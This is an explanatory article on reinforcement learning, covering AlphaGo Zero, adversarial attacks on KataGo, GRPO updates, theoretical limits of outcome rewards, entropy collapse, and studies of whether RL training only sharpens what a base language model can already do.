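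AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it had the same type of network and learning algorithm but started from human games. Zero beat it 89–11, but Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so a program that first imitated people and then learned by self-play became far better than any person. Since nobody expects language models to do without pretraining, Master is a better precedent for them than AlphaGo Zero.

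Much of the strength came from looking ahead, as the last row shows. Without search, the same network was rated more than 2,100 points lower, slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

Self-play also produced new knowledge of the game. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. It later found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. Oddly, it learned about ladders only much later in training, although human players learn about them early. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group along a diagonal that may cross the whole board.

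DeepMind then used nearly the same method in AlphaZero to play chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, with the rest drawn.

### What made it possible

The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in a commentary that AIs based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). They could do so in Go because the game has four features that most tasks lack.

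Go has exact rules, so a program can work out exactly what would follow from a move without playing it. AlphaGo Zero's search relied on this, with the legal moves and their consequences built in. DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of a game, which shows that a programmer needn't write the rules down, but it still needed games played by the real rules to learn from and to correct its mistakes.

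Simulation also requires no people or experiments, because everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules. A program can therefore turn more computing power directly into more data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which comes to more than 1.5 trillion simulations at 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. The computing was expensive, though. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts AlphaZero's training in Go at roughly 1.5 million hours on Google's AI chips, and attributes much of the cost of such training to starting every game from an empty board. Costs have since fallen a great deal. Jang had about $10,000 of donated computing for his whole project and spent about $3,000 on the final run, though he could train against a strong existing program, which DeepMind couldn't.

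The result of a game is unambiguous. Human Go players often stop early and agree on who owns which territory, which a computer can't easily imitate, so AlphaGo Zero trained under a scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final board. Because its reward came from this rule and not from a reward model, the program couldn't raise its score by exploiting a judge's errors.

Finally, in self-play the opponent improves along with the player. A beginner who only plays professionals loses every game and learns little from the losses about which moves were better. In self-play the two sides are equally strong, so each has about an even chance of winning, which is when a win-or-lose result is most informative. This was true throughout training, from the first hour, when both sides played randomly, to the last day, when both were superhuman.

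Formal mathematics, in which a computer checks each step of a proof, resembles Go in several of these ways. DeepMind later adapted the approach to formal mathematics in AlphaProof.

### Positions far from its own games

Learning only from self-play has a drawback. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a similar kind of self-play. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

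Their first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such situations and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

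With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97% of games. More search helped KataGo a little. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million simulations per move, and 72% at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search probably didn't help much because it only averages the network's estimates, and if those are wrong for nearly every position that contains such a ring, the average will be wrong too.

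Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this type. That made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found a working attack against each.

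| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move for the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training from ring positions | Tempting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, five months later | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new training | A new form of ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
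| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual network | A ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but failed to generalise. People find the various rings about equally easy to handle, while KataGo's networks had to learn them almost one by one.

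Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent plays at its own strength and judges positions the same way has little reason to explore rings, because neither side knows how to exploit them. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, offer some evidence that self-play isn't the whole explanation. They trained a network of the usual type on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, its estimated chance of falling for the attack was still 70%. A network that mixed in transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, cut this to 24%. However, the other defences failed only when someone trained a new attacker against them, and Ju and colleagues did not do this for their network.

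Smaller games show the same weakness without an attacker. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, has a perfect solver, so researchers can check every move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on it. In 60 games against itself, the program matched the solver on 79% of moves but never played a perfect game. In 56 positions reached through random legal moves, it matched the solver only 59% of the time. This was a small test of a small program, but the result is consistent with the attacks on KataGo.

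So RL moved these programs from the distribution of human games to the distribution of their own games. They play far better than people in positions like the ones they trained on, but in other positions they can lose to a strategy that wouldn't fool an amateur, and search doesn't reliably prevent this.

### A better move at every turn

Jang's main interest is why AlphaGo learned so efficiently compared with language models. The search produces a better choice for every move the program makes, even in games it loses, so a 300-move game yields about 300 corrections. Each correction is a set of probabilities over the possible moves, which gives the network more information than the best move alone would.

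For contrast, Jang imagines training a Go program the way most developers apply RL to language models. Two nearly identical players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and player A wins 51. In 99 of the games, neither player did anything unusual and the result was luck. In the other, A found a better move by chance. An algorithm that reinforces every move of every winner therefore has one useful example among roughly 30,000 moves. Millions of games would provide enough signal, but learning would be slow because the algorithm has to learn which actions led to wins. For a language model, as the podcast's host Dwarkesh Patel put it, the algorithm must find which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

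An obvious remedy would be to give language models a tree search too. Jang says researchers at Google tried tree structures for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and he thinks it is too early to say whether the idea can work. A Go network can learn to judge unfinished games well enough to cut the search short, but nobody has an equally reliable way to judge a half-finished argument. The search rule also depends on counting how often it has tried each move. In language, those counts would rarely rise above one, because there are so many ways to continue that a model will hardly ever produce the same step of reasoning twice.

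Programs can also get better targets without tree search. Programs for the video game StarCraft couldn't easily search ahead, so, as Jang describes it, their developers used RL to train a separate player to beat each fixed opponent, then trained the main player to copy these specialists. But the specialists still had to learn from wins and losses, so the problem of assigning credit remains in their training.

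Jang adds that AlphaGo did not start with a success rate of zero, because even a random player sometimes beats another random player, whereas a language model needs pretraining before any of its attempts succeed.

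## What a reinforcement learning update does to a language model

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model trained with RLVR is usually scored only on its final answer. The training algorithm has to use that one score to adjust the probabilities of thousands of tokens.

### One update, step by step

A common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced to train a mathematics model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek wanted an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needed fewer computing resources. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's attempts with one another.

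For each problem, the current model generates a group of attempts. A program checks every final answer and gives attempt i a reward Rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes the attempt's advantage, which measures how far it beat the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of 64 attempts the results are as follows.

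| Correct attempts out of 64 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

When one of 64 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 63 times the size of each failure's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the hardest prompts can therefore give a strong signal when a few attempts succeed. It adds that GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than related methods, because it calculates each attempt's advantage only by comparison with the others in its group. But if all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, which *RePO* (2025) lists as a weakness of GRPO on problems that are much too easy or much too hard.

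The algorithm next moves the network's weights in the direction that raises Aᵢ · log p for every token of attempt i, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model chose between two tokens, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and picked the less likely one in a successful attempt. The gradient raises that token's score in the softmax and lowers the other's. A small update might raise the chosen token's probability from 20% to about 23%. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped, which is the credit assignment problem Jang described.

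GRPO also limits how much the model changes. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band such as 0.8 to 1.2. It can also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and a reference model, often the model training started from.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one problem also changes what the model does on others. RL could not teach general skills without this effect, but the effect can also damage abilities that no training problem exercises.

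### The best answer under a penalty

With a penalty for leaving the base model, it is possible to calculate where training would end if it worked perfectly. Let π₀(y | x) be the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The aim is to choose the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with answers y drawn from π. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer, while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, gives

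π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the total one. The optimum is the base model's own distribution with rewarded answers weighted more heavily. An answer to which π₀ gives zero probability still has zero probability afterwards.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.2, that factor is about 148, which raises a 1% chance of a correct answer to 60% but a one-in-a-billion chance to only about one in 7 million. Raising the one-in-a-billion chance to 50% would take a much weaker penalty, with β about 0.048.

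Wu and colleagues show that the ideal formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their frequencies relative to one another. They also show that under this formula the expected pass@k can't fall for any k. But in their tests of real models with many attempts per question, the base model alone solved more questions than the RL-trained model alone did, so actual training must differ from the ideal formula.

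For a model with a separate score for every complete answer, a policy-gradient update changes the score of answer y, on average, in proportion to π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄), where r̄ is the model's average reward on prompt x. If one correct answer has a probability of 30% and another 0.3%, the common one's score rises 100 times as much on average, because the model samples it 100 times as often. Its lead over the rare answer therefore grows, even though both earn the same reward.

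Wu and colleagues point out that because a softmax never gives exactly zero, reweighting can raise a correct answer from a very low probability to one where people would actually see it. The formula leaves out the difficulty of finding that answer. It treats the reward of every possible answer as known, but a training algorithm learns only the rewards of the answers it has sampled.

### Ten steps and thirty steps

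Suppose a problem takes 10 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. On average, one attempt in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 succeeds. A group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Training is slow but workable, because the rare successes get very large advantages.

With 30 steps, the chance of success is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, so only one group in 17 million would contain a success. At 100 tokens per step, the model would write about 3 trillion tokens per success. In any realistic run, every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer.

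Suppose the model trains on the short problems first, and this raises its success rate on each step to 90%. If the long problems use the same kinds of steps, about 4% of attempts at a 30-step problem now succeed (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). About 94% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success, so training on the long problems can begin. The 30-step solutions were outside the base model's support in the working sense, and training on easier problems brought them inside without anyone supplying an example.

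This approach works only if there are enough problems of intermediate difficulty and their steps overlap. The example is also too pessimistic because it assumes that any mistake ruins the attempt. If the model noticed half of its wrong steps and redid them, it would get each step right two times in three and solve the 30-step problem about once in 190,000 attempts. That is still a low success rate, but it is about 5,600 times higher than before.

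A process reward, which scores each step, can reduce the number of attempts even more. If a reliable checker judges each step as the model writes it, the model can retry a rejected step until it passes. Each step takes two tries on average, so a 30-step solution takes about 60 tries instead of a billion complete attempts.

### The cost on and off the support

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved theorems with the same structure in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. In their model, every response has N tokens, each token has k possible values, and every prompt x has exactly one correct response y*(x). The probability of the next token is a softmax of ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a fixed description of the prompt and the tokens so far, and w is the vector of weights that training adjusts. They also assume that some weight vector of length one scores the correct next token above every alternative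 by a margin of at least γ, as long as the earlier tokens are correct. A smaller γ means a harder task.

They count reward queries, meaning the responses or partial responses that someone has to check. The following numbers of queries are needed to reach an error of ε, meaning a probability ε of a wrong response, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Situation | Reward queries |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α | (1/α + 1/ε) / γ² |
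| Outcome reward, base model no better than random guessing | (kᴺ + 1/ε) / γ² |
| Process reward, base model no better than random guessing | (Nk + 1/ε) / γ² |

On the support, learning takes a modest number of samples. If α and ε are both 1%, the term in brackets is 200. Off the support, the model has to find one sequence among kᴺ, and each failed attempt rules out only one. With two options per step and 30 steps, kᴺ is about a billion and Nk is 60, as in the example above.

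Real base models do well on some prompts and very badly on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this variation with the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). If all prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model gives the correct response, Q(ε) is roughly the probability at the point where a share ε of the prompts rank lower. The number of queries needed to bring the overall error below ε with outcome rewards grows as 1/Q(ε), up to a maximum of kᴺ. For example, if a base model gives the correct response at least a 10% chance on 95% of prompts and practically none on the other 5%, RL can bring the error down to a little over 5% with few queries, but reducing it further takes a number of queries exponential in N.

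Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm avoids this in general. For any learner that uses only outcome rewards, some task requires about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) queries. A better pretraining algorithm doesn't help in the worst case, because with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any supervised learner can do no better than random guessing on its hardest share ε of prompts. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training reaches an error of about ε, so RL has little to add. They call this the base model barrier.

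The process reward removes the exponential dependence on response length because the model needs only a reasonable chance of choosing the right next token after a correct beginning. Even random guessing among k possible tokens gives a chance of at least 1/k. The algorithm in this analysis samples a token, checks whether the response is correct so far, and samples again if it isn't.

A small simulation matched the theory. It used a linear model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained on responses 128 tokens long, with prompts scattered around 32 centres. After supervised training, the model's probability of the correct response was below 10⁻¹² at four of the centres. After 4,000 steps of RL with outcome rewards, each on 1,024 new prompts, the probability was still near zero at all four. RL with process rewards raised the average probability across the four.

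Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Post-training raised the chance of success on most problems, but both models had a likelihood quantile of zero for the hardest ones. With only 64 attempts, though, the measured value can be zero even when the true chance of success is several percent, which is well inside the support.

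### What the linear model leaves out

In the linear model φ is fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. A real network can change its internal representation of a problem, and what it learns on one kind of problem may make another kind easier. In the linear model, all prompts also come from one distribution and all responses have the same length, so it doesn't cover training on short problems before long ones, which is how the 30-step example became solvable. The exponential lower bounds apply to worst cases, and they don't show that mathematics or programming is one of them.

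The assumption of one correct response makes the barrier look higher than it is for most language tasks, where a correct solution can take many forms. It also makes the process reward look more powerful. In the theorem, a partial response is rewarded only if it matches the beginning of the one correct response, so whoever supplies the reward effectively knows the answer. Real checkers give less information. For example, a program that verifies formal proofs can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof, so a model could be rewarded for any number of valid but useless steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how an algorithm could learn an accurate process reward, and how their results change when rewards are noisy.

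In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of answers somebody has to check from the number the model has to generate. The distinction is useful when checking an answer takes a slow experiment or an expert's time. They define the coverage coefficient C as the largest value of π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y, with π* as in the reweighting formula. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one.

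They assume that the reward depends on d known features of an answer, so the reward for one answer says something about others. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can then learn from a number of checks that grows only as d²/ε², even when the base model's coverage is poor. But it still has to generate answers, and they prove that any algorithm needs a number of samples from the model on the order of

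min(C, exp(R_max/β)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Better exploration can therefore save checks, but it can't remove the computing cost of poor coverage. The exponential in the bound is the most by which the formula can multiply any answer's probability. A strong penalty keeps the search cheap only because it keeps the optimum close to the base model. With β at 0.048, the value needed to raise a one-in-a-billion answer to 50%, the exponential is itself about a billion.

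Foster and colleagues also found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with C. Under stronger assumptions about partial answers, exploring token by token depends on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In both their result and the process-reward theorem, long answers become feasible because the model can learn from part of an attempt.

### The narrowing of outputs

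An algorithm that learns only from its own samples needs those samples to stay varied. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures this variety. It is zero when the model always makes the same choice and 0.69 when it chooses between two options with equal probability. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the entropy of the model's token choices often drops sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse.

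*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured this on eleven open models from four families, trained with three algorithms, including GRPO, and no penalty for leaving the base model. After 200 update steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The score R on held-out problems followed the curve

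R = −a · eᴴ + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The curve fits the two percentages well: for a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3, a 73% fall yields 76% of the gain available by the time entropy reaches zero. Fitted to only the first 36 steps, it predicted the next 200 to within about one percentage point. At zero entropy the score is b − a, and the fit treats this as a ceiling. Since a and b hardly depended on the algorithm, the ceiling seems to come from the base model and its data.

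This is some of the best evidence that RL uses up a fixed amount of variety that pretraining supplied, but the curve describes certain training recipes and isn't a general law. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RL on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. They measured the entropy of token choices and of final answers. Answer entropy is low when most attempts end in the same answer.

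| Model | Accuracy, before → after RL | Token entropy | Final-answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO, 32 billion | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

Models trained with ProRL and DAPO improved while their token choices became less predictable, which contradicts the curve. Their final answers did converge, but on a problem with a single right answer, that is partly a result of answering correctly more often. High token entropy is also a poor sign of exploration if a model varies its wording and still arrives at the same answer.

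Reweighting alone can increase variety. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model that gives the right answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33. Raising the right answer to 50% lifts the entropy to 0.69, and raising it to 90% brings the entropy back to 0.33. *The Entropy Mechanism* derives a more general rule that entropy falls when a token's log probability and its advantage rise together, and grows when unlikely tokens do better than likely ones. In practice, the model mostly earns reward from choices it already favoured, which lowers entropy.

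GRPO's limits on the probability ratio may contribute to a loss of entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. One possible reason for the second effect is that the upper limit restrains rare tokens more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token at 1% stops being pushed up once it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit.

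Collapse has drawbacks even when scores rise. If all 64 attempts follow the same wrong path, their advantages are zero, so the update doesn't make the model more likely to try another. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models with worse collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

*The Entropy Mechanism* reports that neither a bonus for high entropy nor the usual KL penalty worked well. It instead finds the small share of tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly, and either drops them from the update or applies the KL penalty only to them. Both methods kept entropy higher and improved the final scores, which is another reason to doubt that the base model alone sets the ceiling.

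### Correcting a few tokens

Even when its samples are varied, the model learns only from its own attempts. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of text it can learn from by letting another model correct a small part of each attempt. The model in training writes a chunk of up to 512 tokens of mathematics, or 128 of code. A judge model then looks for the first wrong step. If it finds one, it deletes everything from that step on and writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and the model in training continues from there. The judge can review an attempt up to four times.

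The training reward still depends only on whether the final answer is right. The algorithm compares the reward for each corrected attempt with the average reward for uncorrected ones, and raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt based on the difference. After an initial phase, Chen and colleagues turn the judge off and continue with ordinary RL.

The 30-step example shows why so few corrections can matter. With each step right 90% of the time, 4% of attempts succeed. A judge that caught every mistake and could fix up to four per attempt would raise that to 82%. If each step were right only half the time, the same judge would raise the success rate from one in a billion to about one in 34,000, which is still too low for a group of 64 attempts to be likely to include a success.

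Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and used another 4-billion-parameter model as the judge. The table shows average accuracy on three competition math benchmarks and three coding benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics, 1.7 billion | Mathematics, 4 billion | Code, 1.7 billion | Code, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 52.5% |
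| GRPO | 17.7% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| SFT on the judge's full solutions, then GRPO | 25.2% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 70.8% |
| An earlier method with expert guidance (MENTOR) | 26.0% | 55.4% | 50.8% | 71.8% |
| Corrections to a few tokens | 35.5% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.6% |

The smaller model gained most, scoring twice as high on mathematics as it did with GRPO. This would be expected if the corrections helped most where the model rarely succeeded alone. For the larger model, the advantage over earlier guidance was under one point, which means little because Chen and colleagues picked the training checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. The larger model scored higher on mathematics than its judge, which scored 43%, but it also did so when trained with GRPO and no judge.

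Performance peaked when the judge had written about 2–4% of the tokens, and with too many corrections the model did worse than with none. Chen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If the model corrects N of its tokens at set positions, and it would have chosen each replacement with probability at least ν, it can reach solutions up to (1/ν)ᴺ times less likely than before. But a solution that the model would be too unlikely to write on its own is hard for it to learn from.

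The judge can also be the untrained version of the same model, given extra information that the model in training cannot see. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained this way scored 52.3% on mathematics, against 47.3% with GRPO. With either kind of judge, the corrections supply something the model lacked while solving the problem, from a better model or from the extra information. The method therefore suits problems that somebody already knows how to solve, and helps less when nobody can recognise the first wrong step.

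## Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

If RL only sharpens a model, the base model should be able to solve everything the RL-trained model can, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction on a wide range of models, and many later studies respond to their results.

### Many attempts, before and after training

The mathematics experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, along with versions that other groups had trained with RL. Most of that training used GRPO on the standard datasets GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and rewarded only a correct final answer. Other experiments used two coding models and one that answers questions about images.

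They drew between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. They calculated the whole pass@k curve from that one batch by counting the correct attempts and working out how often a random selection of k would include at least one. For example, if exactly one of 128 attempts is correct, a random 64 will include it half the time, so the problem adds 0.5 to the pass@64 total.

The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, two models known for strong results on that exam began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still lost the lead. The coding and image models followed the same pattern.

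Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it at several stages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
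| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the held-out score on the first attempt and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the first-attempt score by about three points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than four. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from a different source, the model solved slightly more at 256 attempts after 150 steps than it had before training. Yue and colleagues also tried five other RL algorithms, and the models trained with each of them solved slightly more at 256 attempts than the base model. These differences are only a few problems out of 500, so they don't prove that RL expanded what the model can solve. But the results show that RL doesn't always narrow it, and that the narrowing grows with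 the length of training.

RL also fell well short of fully sharpening the base model. The model trained with the best of the six algorithms solved 28.1% of the held-out problems on the first attempt, while the base model found a correct answer to 69.1% of them within 256 attempts.

### Whether the base model really solved the problems

The base model and the RL-trained model solved almost all the same problems. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, both solved the same 19, the base model alone solved four more, and the RL-trained model alone solved none. On MATH500, with 128 attempts per problem, both solved the same 462, the base model alone solved 18, and the RL-trained model alone solved five. The base model then solved all five of those with 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model would probably also have solved some of the 18 with 1,024 attempts, so the comparison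 is better evidence that the two sets of solved problems are similar than that the base model's is larger.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning, since those seemed easy to guess. Of the remaining hard problems that they could judge, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, and the RL-trained model to four out of six. In one 1,058-token solution, the base model, which had no RL training, calculated a negative number of people, wrote that there must be an error, and reworked the problem.

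The hand checks show that many of the rare successes are real, but they cover too few AIME problems to determine which model has more real ones. Luck probably helps the base model more. The entropy figures from Wu and colleagues showed that RL-trained models give fewer distinct final answers. A base model that can't solve a problem may spread its attempts over many numbers, which makes it more likely that one of 1,024 attempts will be right by accident. Lucky guesses can't explain the coding results, though.

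Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on 16 solutions by each model to each of two AIME problems. The RL-trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the most predictable of the base model's own. They concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. This evidence is weaker than it looks because perplexity is an average. RL could have taught the model to make a few unlikely choices at the right moments, and these would barely change the perplexity. If a solution of 1,000 tokens contains five that the base model would choose only once in 10,000 times, its perplexity rises by less than 5%, but the solution becomes about 10²⁰ times less likely.

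The best control was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It stayed well above its base model across the whole curve, so the test can detect an expansion beyond the base model's abilities.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model", though they restrict this claim to current methods. They suggest that the pretrained model makes exploration possible but also limits it, because most attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are nonsense and earn no reward. Better exploration, larger training runs, or training in which the model acts over many turns and gets feedback might change the result.

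### The same gains without training

If RL only sharpens the base model, a different way of sampling from that model might give the same improvement without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling complete answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, which differs from lowering the temperature.

Suppose a model starts with method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. After A, it splits evenly among ten answers, so each has a probability of 6%. After B, it always gives the same answer, which has a probability of 40%. Sampling one token at a time at a temperature of 0.25 makes the model start with A about 84% of the time. Raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and renormalizing instead gives the answer from B a probability of over 99%.

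The algorithm can't list every possible answer, so it starts with one, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onward, and tends to keep whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. On mathematics, coding and graduate-level science questions, it came close to RL-trained models and sometimes exceeded them. The method uses no reward, but it generates much more text per answer. It works because the base model's most likely complete answers tend to be right, and sharpening would exploit the same tendency. So for the kind of RL in that comparison, most of the improvement on the first attempt can be explained without any new ability.

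In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, so that they could compare each model's behaviour after RL with its pretraining data. RL pushed each model towards one dominant style of answer, amplifying a pattern already in the mixture. But RL on simpler questions also improved performance on harder ones, which repeating familiar answers wouldn't obviously do.

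### What a fall in pass@256 can show

The curves cross partly because ordinary RL doesn't try to raise pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, worked out how little it would gain by doing so. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

At p = 1/8, the estimate when one of eight attempts succeeds, this rate is practically zero for k = 256, because pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Training on that problem can still raise the score on the first attempt, but its only possible effect on pass@256 is to lower it, by making the model less varied on other problems.

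In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with reinforcement learning on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight went to problems that the model already solved seven or eight times out of eight, up from 16.0%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, from 37.3% to 37.7%. They lowered pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after epoch five would have lost almost no first-attempt accuracy and avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

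Early in this training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance explains part of this change, because a model with a constant 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time. The same group ran a more convincing experiment in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so the updates could only make wrong answers less likely, and some of the freed probability presumably went to right ones.

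GRPO can't learn from a problem when every attempt fails, because the advantages are then all zero. Such problems need outside help, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to provide it.

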